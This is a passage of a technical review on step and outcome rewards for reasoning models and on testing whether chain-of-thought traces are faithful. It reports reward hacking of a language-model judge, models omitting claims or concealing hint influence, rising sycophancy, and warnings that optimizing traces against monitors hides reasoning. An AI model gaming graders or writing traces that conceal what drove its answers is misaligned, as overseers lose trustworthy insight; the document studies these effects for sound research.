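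The wide ranges in the table come from disagreement between raters. For the few-shot policy with a trace error of 19.8%, at least one rater found an error in 31.7% of solutions, but both did in only 7.9%. Across the evaluation, two raters gave the same verdict on 87% of solutions, but raters who labelled at random in the same proportions would agree about 80% of the time, because most solutions are correct. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

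Raters had agreed much more on the training data, with a kappa of 0.915 for locating the first error. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer often contains a clear mistake, whereas an error in a solution with a correct answer can be subtle. One rater marked a solution wrong because of a blank line before the answer, though the researchers considered the solution correct.

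This uncertainty affects the comparison between the two few-shot policies with ORM reranking. Average trace error was 12.4% for the policy trained on final answers and 5.5% for the one trained with the ORM, but both raters found an error in 2.1% and 2.6% of their solutions, respectively. The entire advantage of ORM training therefore comes from solutions on which the raters disagreed, which may contain real but subtle errors or just unclear writing. The results support a broad difference between the few-shot policy trained on final answers and the supervised policies, but they can't be used to rank the five reranked supervised policies, whose trace errors all lie between 3.4% and 4.4%.

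Sounder steps may also make it easier to identify problems a model should not answer. When the supervised model with PRM reranking skipped the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction. The error of the few-shot policy trained on final answers fell only threefold. The researchers suggest that a reward model can estimate confidence better when correct answers come with correct steps.

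### Rewards for claims that a program can check

Checking steps with a program avoids disagreement between raters but covers only some of what a solution contains. Kim and colleagues tested this kind of checking in chess with a method they call verifiable process supervision (VPS). They first fine-tuned models on 10,000 synthetic analyses in a fixed format, then trained them for 300 updates with GRPO on chess puzzles. Outcome-only training rewarded the quality of the chosen move, while VPS added a reward for the claims in the analysis.

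The program checks seven kinds of claim:

- the chance of winning after a move,
- the material advantage, measured in pawns,
- the best continuation for both sides,
- which piece the move captures,
- whether it gives check,
- whether it forces checkmate,
- whether the final choice is the move to which the analysis gave the highest chance of winning.

Numerical claims can get partial credit. A stated chance of winning earns full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure, and credit falls steadily to zero at a difference of 10 points. The step reward is a weighted average of the seven scores, so it can't exceed 1 however much the model writes. A missing claim scores 0, which removes the incentive to leave out difficult ones.

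The weights all start at about 0.14 and change during training to favor the kinds of claim that recently scored worst. Models quickly learned to recognize checks, so the weight on those claims fell to its minimum of 0.05 within 20 updates. Predicting the best continuation stayed difficult, and its weight rose to 0.24. Adjusting the weights made little difference compared with fixed weights after fine-tuning on 10,000 positions, but it lowered the error in the stated chance of winning by 15% when the model had first learned from a million positions.

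The table shows the main results. "Win-rate error" is the average error in the stated chance of winning, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Consistency" is the share of positions in which the model chose the move it had rated highest.

| Model | Training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-8B | Outcome-only GRPO | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.721 |
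| Qwen3-8B | VPS | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning only | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Outcome-only GRPO | 0.541 | 0.732 | 0.312 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | VPS | 0.545 | 0.286 | 0.985 |

After outcome-only training, both models found the best move more than twice as often, but their analyses got worse. R1-Distill-Llama-8B followed its own ratings in fewer than a third of positions. With VPS, move accuracy was about the same, and consistency returned to its earlier level or slightly above. The extra checks increased the time per update only from about 610 seconds to 630, because the researchers had run the chess engine on all positions in advance.

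Some of this decline comes from missing claims, which make the analysis less informative but not wrong. If a model gives no chance of winning for a move, the evaluation records the largest possible error. After outcome-only training, Qwen3-4B had a win-rate error of 1.0 and a consistency of 0, even though it still found the best move in 55% of positions. Real estimates would hardly be off by 100 percentage points in every position, so the model had almost certainly stopped giving them.

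The written steps also contained errors. The share of captures that Qwen3-8B described correctly fell from 0.399 to 0.215 with outcome-only training and rose to 0.615 with VPS. In the researchers' examples, the model trained only on outcomes also claimed a "forced mate in 10" for several moves, with almost the same analysis each time.

#### Does VPS improve more than it rewards?

VPS did well mostly on metrics that were also part of its reward. A model trained to state accurate chances of winning should state them more accurately when tested. The gains would show that its reasoning is sounder in general only if they extended to something the training didn't reward.

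The GSM8K experiments partly test this. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with two step rewards, one for correct arithmetic in the steps and one for a final answer that matches the conclusion of the reasoning. They also trained versions with only one of the two.

| Training | Accuracy | Step arithmetic | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
| Fine-tuning, then outcome-only GRPO | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
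| Arithmetic reward without consistency reward | 0.753 | 0.906 | 0.817 |
| Consistency reward without arithmetic reward | 0.752 | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| VPS with both | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

The version with only the consistency reward got 86.3% of its arithmetic claims right, compared with 65.8% after outcome-only training. Similarly, the arithmetic reward raised consistency from 0.621 to 0.817. Each reward therefore improved the metric it didn't target, although both metrics are narrow and use the same structured format.

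In the table, outcome-only training lowered this model's consistency but slightly raised its step arithmetic, from 0.638 to 0.658, although according to the paper's summary it degrades both. Arithmetic did get worse, from 0.669 to 0.618, in a separate experiment with the base version of the same model.

Neither metric is the same as trace error. The face mask solution in the first section would get full marks for arithmetic, consistency and accuracy, because both multiplications are right and the last line gives the correct answer, even though part of its reasoning is nonsense. Human ratings like those of Uesato and colleagues would show how many such errors remain after VPS.

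Kim and colleagues also had three language models grade the chess analyses from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. At equal move accuracy, Qwen3-8B averaged 3.42 when trained with VPS and 2.58 when trained with outcome-only GRPO. One judge, Claude Opus 4.6, gave grades that correlated well with a human annotator's on 50 analyses.

But these grades don't measure whether the steps are correct. The judges were told not to assess numerical accuracy when grading relevance and completeness, and the clarity scale favored explicit evaluations and chances of winning, which the VPS format always includes. The outcome-only model in this comparison had not been fine-tuned on that format, so its lower grades partly reflect a different writing style. The gap was much smaller for relevance, which depends most on choosing sensible moves to analyze (2.86 compared with 2.50).

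#### A language model as the source of the reward

Kim and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini's grades for the four qualities as rewards, together with the reward for a good move. Two other models then graded the resulting analyses.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average grade from GPT-4o | Average grade from Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only GRPO | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini's grades added | 2.25 | 2.65 |
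| VPS | 3.42 | 3.50 |

Adding GPT-4o-mini's grades to the reward didn't raise the grades from either of the other judges. GPT-4o's grades fell well below the ones it gave for outcome-only training. The policy had learned to write informal text that sounded like someone thinking aloud, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4o-mini treated self-questioning as a sign of careful reasoning. Training also took about 25% longer.

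This is a small example of reward hacking, detected using independent judges. The example covers only one fairly weak judge that graded whole analyses for general qualities. A stronger model that looked for specific false claims might do better, since the best prompted models were good at finding wrong steps in the ProcessBench tests described earlier.

*Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) also proposes rewards from programs that verify each step. Kim and colleagues describe that method as suited to structured tasks, where the form of the intermediate steps is known beforehand, whereas VPS uses fine-tuning to create a checkable structure. This difference matters in practice because a task with fixed steps needs no synthetic analyses.

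### Do final-answer rewards already favor sound steps?

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding correct final answers also improves the reasoning that leads to them. If so, step rewards are less necessary.

Their argument assumes that sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Let α be the chance of a correct answer after sound reasoning, β the chance after flawed reasoning, and p the share of solutions with sound reasoning. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

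- (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound solutions,
- −p(α − β)/σ for flawed ones,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When α is greater than β, the update therefore makes sound reasoning more probable on average.

Suppose a policy writes 100 solutions to a problem. Sixty are sound (p = 0.6), and 54 of those reach the correct answer (α = 0.9). The other 40 are flawed, but 12 of them also reach it (β = 0.3). The average advantage is then 0.51 for sound solutions and −0.76 for flawed ones.

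These averages include solutions with wrong answers. The 66 solutions with correct answers all have an advantage of 0.72, whether or not their steps are sound. If training removes every wrong answer and keeps the same proportions of sound and unsound solutions among the correct ones, the share of sound solutions rises from 60% to 82%, but trace error stays at 12/66, or 18%. At that point every solution earns the same reward, so α and β are both 1 and the outcome reward can't improve the steps further.

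Wen and colleagues instead expect β, the probability that bad reasoning reaches a correct answer, to fall during training as chance links between the two weaken. This could happen if sound methods carry over from one problem to another but lucky mistakes don't. The theorem takes the answer rates as given, so whether β falls has to be tested empirically.

#### Counting only sound solutions

To test their claim, Wen and colleagues modify a common metric called Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the correct answer. Their version, CoT-Pass@K, requires at least one attempt to have both a correct answer and correct reasoning. If four of a model's ten attempts have the correct answer, but only one of those four also has correct reasoning, then Pass@3 is 0.83 and CoT-Pass@3 is 0.30.

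One study compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, using rewards for correct final answers. On Pass@K, which checks only the final answer, the base model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew. Some researchers had taken this as a sign that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. On CoT-Pass@K, which also checks the reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. Many of the base model's correct answers came from flawed reasoning.

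The results on other benchmarks were weaker. On MATH-500 and AMC23 the difference was small, because the base model also soon produced sound solutions. There was no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and has answers in more varied forms than the training data.

The researchers also repeated the DAPO training and used a model to judge what share of the solutions with correct answers had sound reasoning (the complement of trace error). This share rose from the first updates, which is evidence that outcome rewards can improve the original mix of sound and flawed solutions. But it rose slowly. After 180 rounds of training, each with 16 gradient updates, the policy answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, yet a substantial share of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. On such problems the outcome reward provides little further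 training signal, whereas a step reward could still distinguish between the solutions.

#### Objections

The judge was an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Wen and colleagues had it assess every solution several times, applied three voting rules, and checked some of its verdicts on hard problems by hand. They acknowledge that it can make mistakes. None of the voting rules would remove a systematic bias. For example, the judge could wrongly mark the base model's shorter explanations as incomplete reasoning, which would make the trained model look better than it is.

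The main comparison also covers only mathematics and one pair of models. It includes no policy trained with step rewards, so it shows that outcome rewards can improve the steps, but not whether step rewards would improve them more.

The assumption that α is greater than β can also fail. Wen and colleagues accept that a model may have learned a false shortcut that often gives the correct answer, and training can then reinforce the flawed reasoning. If the model can find the answer without using its written steps, α and β may be nearly equal, and the steps then receive almost no training signal.

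Results on a wider set of tasks fit this second possibility. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with rewards for final answers on 40 tasks, including algorithms and puzzles. To measure how complete the written reasoning was, they removed the answer from it and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times.

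Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. In a matrix task, for example, accuracy can improve while the reasoning shrinks to a general plan without intermediate results. Sufficiency improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. The researchers suggest that the model could solve many of the other tasks without written reasoning.

Clearly written false steps can also lead GPT-4o-mini to the same answer twice, so this metric doesn't test correctness. A low score still means that a reader couldn't check how the answer follows from the steps. Yu and colleagues raised low scores in two ways, by fine-tuning the model on a small amount of good reasoning before reinforcement learning and by adding a reward for sufficiency. Training with the added reward matched the accuracy of outcome-only training. That reward applies to the reasoning as a whole, so improving the written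 steps doesn't always require scoring each one.

The findings of Wen, Kim and Yu therefore conflict less than they seem to. A model can rarely solve a hard competition problem without many correct steps, so rewarding the answer also rewards most of those steps. In chess, a model can pick a good move without accurately stating its chance of winning, and those statements became less accurate under outcome-only training.

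### Grading whole proofs

A proof has no final number that a program could check, so the reward has to depend on the reasoning itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs and a verifier, also a language model, that checks them for errors. Training rewards the proof writer for proofs that the verifier rates highly, and encourages it to find and fix problems in its own work before submitting it.

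A verifier can also report errors that don't exist, which would teach the proof writer to avoid good steps. DeepSeek therefore added what it calls meta-verification, which checks whether the reported errors are real. According to the paper, this greatly reduced the number of false reports.

Training alternates between the two abilities. As the proofs become harder to assess, the system spends more computation on verifying them and uses the resulting labels to improve the verifier without human annotators. This addresses a weakness of fixed PRMs, which become less reliable as the policy changes. PRIME's updates rely on a comparison with known answers, but these new labels come from models, so an error that both the verifier and the meta-verification miss can enter the training data.

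*DeepSeekMath-V2* reports strong performance on competition mathematics. A competition proof earns full marks only if its steps are correct, so these results are more relevant to soundness than accuracy on problems with numerical answers. The system combines a trained verifier, meta-verification, self-checking and additional computation, so its overall performance doesn't show how much the reward for better proofs contributed.

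## Do step rewards make the reasoning faithful?

There is little evidence that step rewards make reasoning faithful. A process reward model (PRM) scores the text of a step, and a model can write a correct step without using it to reach its answer. Other rewards have made traces more informative about what influenced an answer, but they score how the answer relates to the trace or the prompt, not whether each step is correct.

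### Correct steps that play no part in the answer

A model that copies the answer to the pens problem from a stray note might write "The note says 6, so I'll use that", or it might write out the calculations of solution A. Both traces earn an outcome reward of 1.

A PRM trained to recognize correct steps could give the calculations an average score of 0.95 and the admission 0.3, because copying a note isn't a valid step towards the solution. If the trainer adds half the average step score to the outcome reward of 1, the totals are 1.48 and 1.15. Training then favors the calculations, even though they played no part in producing the answer. These scores are made up, but the calculations get the higher total whenever the PRM scores a worked solution higher than an admission.

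*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this preference for plausible explanations over faithful ones "faithfulness bias". Reward models receive only the generated text, not the computation behind it. One remedy it describes is to give the reward model extra information about which of the policy's internal states influenced the answer.

The step reward in P2S, from Zhong and colleagues, comes somewhat closer to measuring influence, because it compares the model's predictions after the written text with its predictions after a masked version of that text. But these are predictions of a reference solution, not of the model's own answer.

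### How researchers test faithfulness

#### Cutting or editing the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut traces off early or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the final answer changed. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues turned the early cutoff test into a score called causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut the trace after each token, make the model answer immediately, and compare the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full trace. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal, and average it over all cuts to get CIR.

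If a model gives the answer 6 a probability of 0.98 after the full trace but only 0.10 after a cut, the divergence at that cut is 0.48. If the probability after the cut is already 0.95, the divergence is 0.003. A CIR near 0 means the model would have given the same answer with little or no written reasoning.

A low score doesn't prove that the model ignored its trace. The model may be able to do an easy calculation either internally or in writing, and removing the text tests only whether it needs the text. Testing with inserted mistakes has a similar problem, because a model that notices and corrects a mistake will keep its answer.

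High scores can also mislead, because many traces end by stating the answer and a model may react to that sentence rather than to the reasoning before it. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), corrupting the middle steps had an effect of 0.083 on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.595 for corrupting the closing answer text. The paper warns that PRMs may have the same weakness and credit steps that are consistent with the stated answer, whether or not those steps contributed to it.

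Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, tested how much the scores from the two kinds of edit depend on where the information sits in the reasoning. They inserted one sentence that revealed the answer and left the rest unchanged. Depending on the sentence's position, the score from cutting the trace ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, and the score from inserting mistakes ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

Their alternative is to shuffle the lines of the trace without changing the wording. The score is the average log-probability per token of the model's answer after the original trace, minus the mean of that value after two shuffled versions. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after the original and 0.5 after each shuffled version, the score is ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59. In the test with the inserted sentence, the score stayed between 0.07 and 0.12.

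Some sound arguments consist of independent observations that work in any order, and the shuffling test would give these a low score. The probabilities also come from a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so the score measures how much the order of the lines affects the starting model's predictions. That model may use a trace differently from the policy that wrote it.

#### Planting hints

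Another test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is 32. If the hint changes the model's answer, researchers check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. Yu, Chen and colleagues use four kinds of hint and have another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge the traces. They take this design from Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

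This test is useful because the researchers planted the hint, so they know one thing that influenced the answer. But it doesn't measure influences they didn't plant, and a trace that mentions the hint may still be wrong about everything else. A model could also get a perfect score by claiming in every trace that a hint had influenced it. The test should therefore include cases where the hint had no effect, so that researchers can count false admissions.

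#### Predicting answers to altered questions

If a trace describes how a model reached its answer, it should help a reader predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a second language model, called a simulator, as the reader. The simulator receives the original question, the trace and the answer, and predicts the first model's answer to the altered question.

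A simulator can often guess correctly from the original answer alone, so Hase and Potts also measure its accuracy without the trace. The difference shows how much the trace helps, though it depends on how capable the simulator is and which questions the researchers alter. A trace that didn't produce the answer can still help with prediction, just as a doctor's summary can help someone predict the next prescription even if the doctor wrote it after deciding.

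### Training on final answers alone

Reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't reliably make a model depend more on its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, and CIR fell on 19 of them. On 18 of the 40, CIR was below 0.1 at the end of training, meaning that cutting the trace hardly changed the model's answer.

They then trained the same model to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks where the first model ended training with both low CIR and traces that another model couldn't use to find the answer, direct answering did about as well, with an average advantage of 5 percentage points. On tasks where at least one of the two scores was high, the model that wrote out its reasoning did 18 points better. This is separate support for the low CIR scores, because it comes from comparing accuracy across training runs, not from editing text.

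Kim and colleagues found something similar in chess when they limited how much a model could write. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-4B, rewarded only for its moves, often wrote long lists of legal moves without meaningful analysis. With a limit of 1,024, its traces settled at about 200 tokens and it reached similar accuracy, so much of the longer text was apparently unnecessary. But training failed to converge with a limit of 512, so the model needed room to write more while exploring.

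The hint test gave a less clear result. Yu, Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it with hints on 27 datasets. Before training, the model acknowledged 20.2% of the hints that changed its answer. After training on final answers, it acknowledged 18.8%. The share fell from 12.9% to 8.1% for hints resembling a grader's code or notes, but rose from 11.1% to 16.0% for hints in metadata.

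### A direct test of step rewards

Few experiments reward steps and then test causally whether the model relies on what it wrote. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) comes close, using models with 2 to 3 billion parameters that answer questions about videos. In each step the model writes a small question, answers it, and gives a time span and a box around part of the image as evidence.

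The researchers black out the boxes that a model cited and have it answer again. As a control, they black out boxes of the same size elsewhere on the same frames. If the model relies on the cited evidence, blacking out the cited boxes should make more of its correct answers wrong than the control does.

| Dataset | Correct answers lost, cited boxes hidden | Correct answers lost, other boxes hidden |
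|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER (simulated collisions) | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| NExT-QA (real videos) | 2.3% | 2.1% |

On both datasets, the cited boxes usually passed a check that they surrounded the right object, so a reward for correct citations would give high scores on both. But the answers depended on the cited boxes only on CLEVRER. One reason they didn't on NExT-QA is that objects stayed visible on about 14 of the 16 frames while a citation covered two, so the model could find the same evidence in other frames. Hiding the named objects on every frame made 10.2% of correct answers wrong, compared with 5.5% for the control.

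Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also trained versions with rewards for the location, necessity and order of the steps. These rewards had no measurable effect on accuracy or on where the citations pointed, though two to three training runs may be too few to detect a small effect. Because the test hides parts of the video without changing the written steps, it can show that an answer needs the cited evidence, but not that the model reached the answer through its written reasoning.

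### Rewarding agreement between the trace and the answer

Some reasoning traces contradict the answer that follows them. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents and to refuse if the documents didn't contain the answer. When asked who had scored the most goals in world football, one model concluded in its trace that the answer was Josef Bican with 805 goals, but then replied that it couldn't find an answer.

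To discourage this, the researchers added a reward based on entailment, meaning that one text logically supports another. An entailment model scores how strongly the trace supports the final decision to answer or refuse. The reward applies to the whole trace, so it doesn't identify a bad step.

The share of traces that supported the final decision rose by 8% on average across two models and three datasets. A combined score for correct answers, appropriate refusals and good citations fell in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.2% on average. An entailment model supplied both the reward and the measure of support, so part of the 8% may reflect text that such models score highly.

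A trace must agree with an answer to explain it, but agreement isn't enough. If a model copies 6 from a stray note and writes solution A, the trace fully supports the answer but doesn't explain how the model got it. The consistency reward Kim and colleagues used in chess has the same limit, because a model could choose the move first and then write ratings to match.

#### Faithfulness to a source text

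Papers on answering questions from documents often call a step faithful when the documents support it. A step reward can improve this kind of faithfulness directly, because a checker can compare each sentence with the documents.

*GRACE* (2026) trained Qwen3 models with such a reward. Training only on answer quality lowered the smallest model's score for supported steps from 67.7 to 63.6 according to one judge, and from 68.2 to 64.8 according to another. In the two larger models, adding a PRM that rewards supported steps improved both answers and steps over the answer reward alone.

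*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gives each sentence a reward of 1 if the source supports it and −1 if not. Models learned to write supported sentences that added no new information, much like the padding that other PRMs encouraged. The paper therefore penalizes sentences that add too little to the most similar earlier one. A supported sentence can still have no influence on the answer, so these results don't show that the models' reasoning became more faithful in the causal sense.

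### Rewarding dependence on the trace

A trainer can also use a causal test as a reward. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added CIR to the reward for a correct answer. They measured CIR at only ten cuts to save computation. CIR rose, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone.

Yu, Chen and colleagues tried the same reward on Gemma-3-4B and compared it with other rewards, including their own, which ranks the correct solutions to each problem by shuffling score. If three solutions are correct, the one with the highest score gets a small bonus, the middle one gets nothing, and the lowest gets a penalty the same size as the bonus. The table shows the results, with accuracy averaged over five kinds of puzzle that weren't in the training data.

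| Training reward | Hints acknowledged (%) | Sycophancy score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 20.2 | 0.106 | 37.0 |
| Final answer only | 18.8 | 0.139 | 41.8 |
| + answer changes when trace is cut | 4.8 | 0.154 | 34.2 |
| + CIR | 10.7 | 0.191 | 34.2 |
| + answer changes when mistakes are inserted | 16.1 | 0.159 | 43.0 |
| + trace is sufficient for another model | 13.3 | 0.106 | 43.8 |
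| + shuffling score (*CRoS*) | 34.0 | 0.218 | 46.8 |

Rewarding CIR roughly halved the share of acknowledged hints, even though CIR is meant to measure faithfulness. Yu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the behavior the reward encouraged. Traces averaged 316 tokens, down from 1,890 with the answer reward alone, and only 30% explicitly derived the answer. If a trace contains little useful information, the model's answer is closer to a guess, and cutting the trace anywhere is more likely to change it.

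Rewarding models for reacting to inserted mistakes made them correct themselves less often, in 12% of traces instead of 18%, which makes an inserted mistake more likely to change the answer. Like step scores, these causal scores are useful on ordinary traces but become less reliable when models are trained to maximize them.

*CRoS* didn't have these side effects, and it also did best on the hint test. Because that test wasn't part of its reward, the result is better evidence than an improvement in the shuffling score. But the model's sycophancy score, which measures how much it gives in to hints, also doubled, and it refused unanswerable questions less often. If the sycophancy score is the share of questions on which a hint changes the answer, hints changed 10.6% of answers before training and 21.8% after training with *CRoS*. Under that reading, the model acknowledged a larger share of the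 hints that changed its answers, but the share of all answers changed by unacknowledged hints still rose from 8.5% to 14.4%.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts train models directly on whether a trace helps to predict behavior. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST), works like this when the altered question is the same question without a hint:

1. The model answers the question with the hint and without it.
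2. A simulator reads the trace from the version with the hint and predicts the model's answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own trace to say openly that the hint influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to write a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the helpful traces more probable and the misleading ones less probable, then the process repeats.

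A model's reasoning can become more faithful even if the model still follows hints. In one example, a user asks whether eating a husband's last donut was wrong and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed and defended that view in its trace. After training, it explained in the trace why the behavior was inconsiderate, then said it would adjust its response to the user's opinion. The answer was the same, but a reader could now predict from the trace what the model would have said without the user's remark.

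To prevent models from claiming influence everywhere, Hase and Potts use the G-mean, which is the square root of the product of two rates. The first is how often the simulator detects a hint that changed the answer, and the second is how often it correctly finds no influence. A model that always claimed influence would score 0, because the second rate would be 0.

With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, CST raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, SNLI, the simulator detected 87% of influential hints after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The simulator didn't improve when it saw only the answers, so the gain came from the traces. Rewriting was about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning with the same reward. It also worked better on hints that weren't in the training data, with a G-mean of 81% compared with 67%.

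The improvement in prediction accuracy was much smaller, about 2 points, when another model altered the questions in more varied ways, for example by asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely one. On two of the four datasets, the trace wasn't responsible for the gain, because the model's answers had become easier to predict even without it.

CST also helped little with hints against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. With Qwen3-235B-A22B, the G-mean for these hints rose only from 53% to 57%, while for hints in favor of an answer it rose from 34% to 72%. Training on planted hints didn't help with the more varied questions, and training on those questions didn't help with planted hints. Models trained this way seem to learn to report particular kinds of influence, so a developer would need training examples for each kind that matters.

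The model's admissions that a hint influenced it also don't prove that the rest of the trace affects the answer. Training teaches the model to make these admissions, and the low rate of false alarms shows that they are informative. Editing an admission and letting the model continue could show whether the answer depends on it.

### The dispute over rewarding the trace

Lightman and colleagues argue that step feedback rewards reasoning a human has endorsed. That gives us good reason to expect steps that people accept as correct, but less reason to expect faithful ones, because people judging a solution see only its text.

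*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a process reward model (PRM) may reward steps that look plausible instead of valid ones, teaching a policy to sound correct while it becomes less reliable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), citing Baker and colleagues, adds that optimizing a reasoning trace against a monitor can make the trace less informative about how the model reaches its decisions. This matters most to developers who read traces to learn why a model did something.

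However, checking a fact in a trace has a different effect from penalizing a thought that looks suspicious. If a program checks the claim "this move captures a knight" against the board, the model can earn the reward by writing a true claim, which makes the trace more accurate. A grader that lowers the reward for admitting to using a hint removes information from the trace, because the model can earn the reward back by leaving out the admission.

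Checking facts can expose some hidden influences. Yu, Chen and colleagues found that models trained with inserted mistakes sometimes wrote the correct expression, then gave a wrong result that matched the hint. An arithmetic checker would catch this, but it wouldn't help if the hint was correct, because the model could copy the answer and still write a flawless calculation.

The distinction is also less clear with a PRM than with a program. A PRM gives each step a single quality score, so an honest but irregular step, like "The note says 6, so I'll use that", may score badly even if nobody intended to punish honesty. A trainer could reduce this risk by scoring only factual claims and not statements about the model's own reasons. The step reward then wouldn't penalize admissions, but it wouldn't encourage the model to write them either.

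### What a KL penalty can preserve

A trace is legible if people can read and follow it, but a legible trace can still be unfaithful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that reinforcement learning on final answers may no longer encourage legible reasoning, especially if developers scale it up, because human-written or human-rated text no longer shapes most of the training. A KL penalty towards a model trained on human-written solutions should counteract this, since that model usually gives unreadable text a low probability.

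The strength of the effect depends on β. With the penalty in the reward, a reward of 1 for a correct answer offsets the penalty for 25 nats of drift at β = 0.04, or 0.05 nats per token in a 500-token trace. At β = 0.001 it offsets the penalty for 1,000 nats, or 2 nats per token. The policy could then make each of its tokens about seven times as probable, on average, as the reference model does, which is easily enough drift to allow an unfamiliar style. Even a strong penalty only keeps the reasoning as legible as the reference model's.

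Faithfulness is harder to preserve this way. The KL divergence over a trace and its answer splits into two parts:

KL(trace and answer) = KL(trace) + average KL(answer, given the trace).

The first part keeps the policy's traces close to what the reference model would write, and the second keeps its answers close to those the reference model would give after the same traces. But the second part is averaged only over traces that the policy writes, and faithfulness also depends on what the policy would answer after a different trace.

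In the pens problem, suppose both models almost always write that 30 pens remain and then answer 6. When an experimenter changes 30 to 35, the reference model answers 7, but the policy still answers 6. If the policy itself writes 35 only once in a million attempts, and the reference model then gives 6 a probability of 0.001, ignoring the 35 adds only about 0.000007 nats to the divergence. The KL penalty is therefore almost the same for a model that uses its trace and one that doesn't.

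The reference model's reasoning may not be faithful to begin with. Fine-tuning on human solutions teaches a model to write similar steps, but it doesn't ensure that the model derives its answers from them. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy make this point about their own fine-tuning, and they added a second loss that penalizes the model for giving the correct answer after a trace with a corrupted step.

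The text a model is fine-tuned on before reinforcement learning can still matter a lot. On eight tasks where the traces had almost no influence, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini. They left out the final answers, so the model learned how to reason about the tasks but not the solutions. With 64 explanations, CIR ended at about 0.4 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.05 without them.

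That comparison changed the starting model, not the KL penalty, and the explanations came from another language model instead of people. A direct test would be to train the same model at several values of β, have people rate how readable the traces are, and measure faithfulness using edits and hints. If readability improved with β but faithfulness didn't, the penalty would be preserving only the style of the reasoning.
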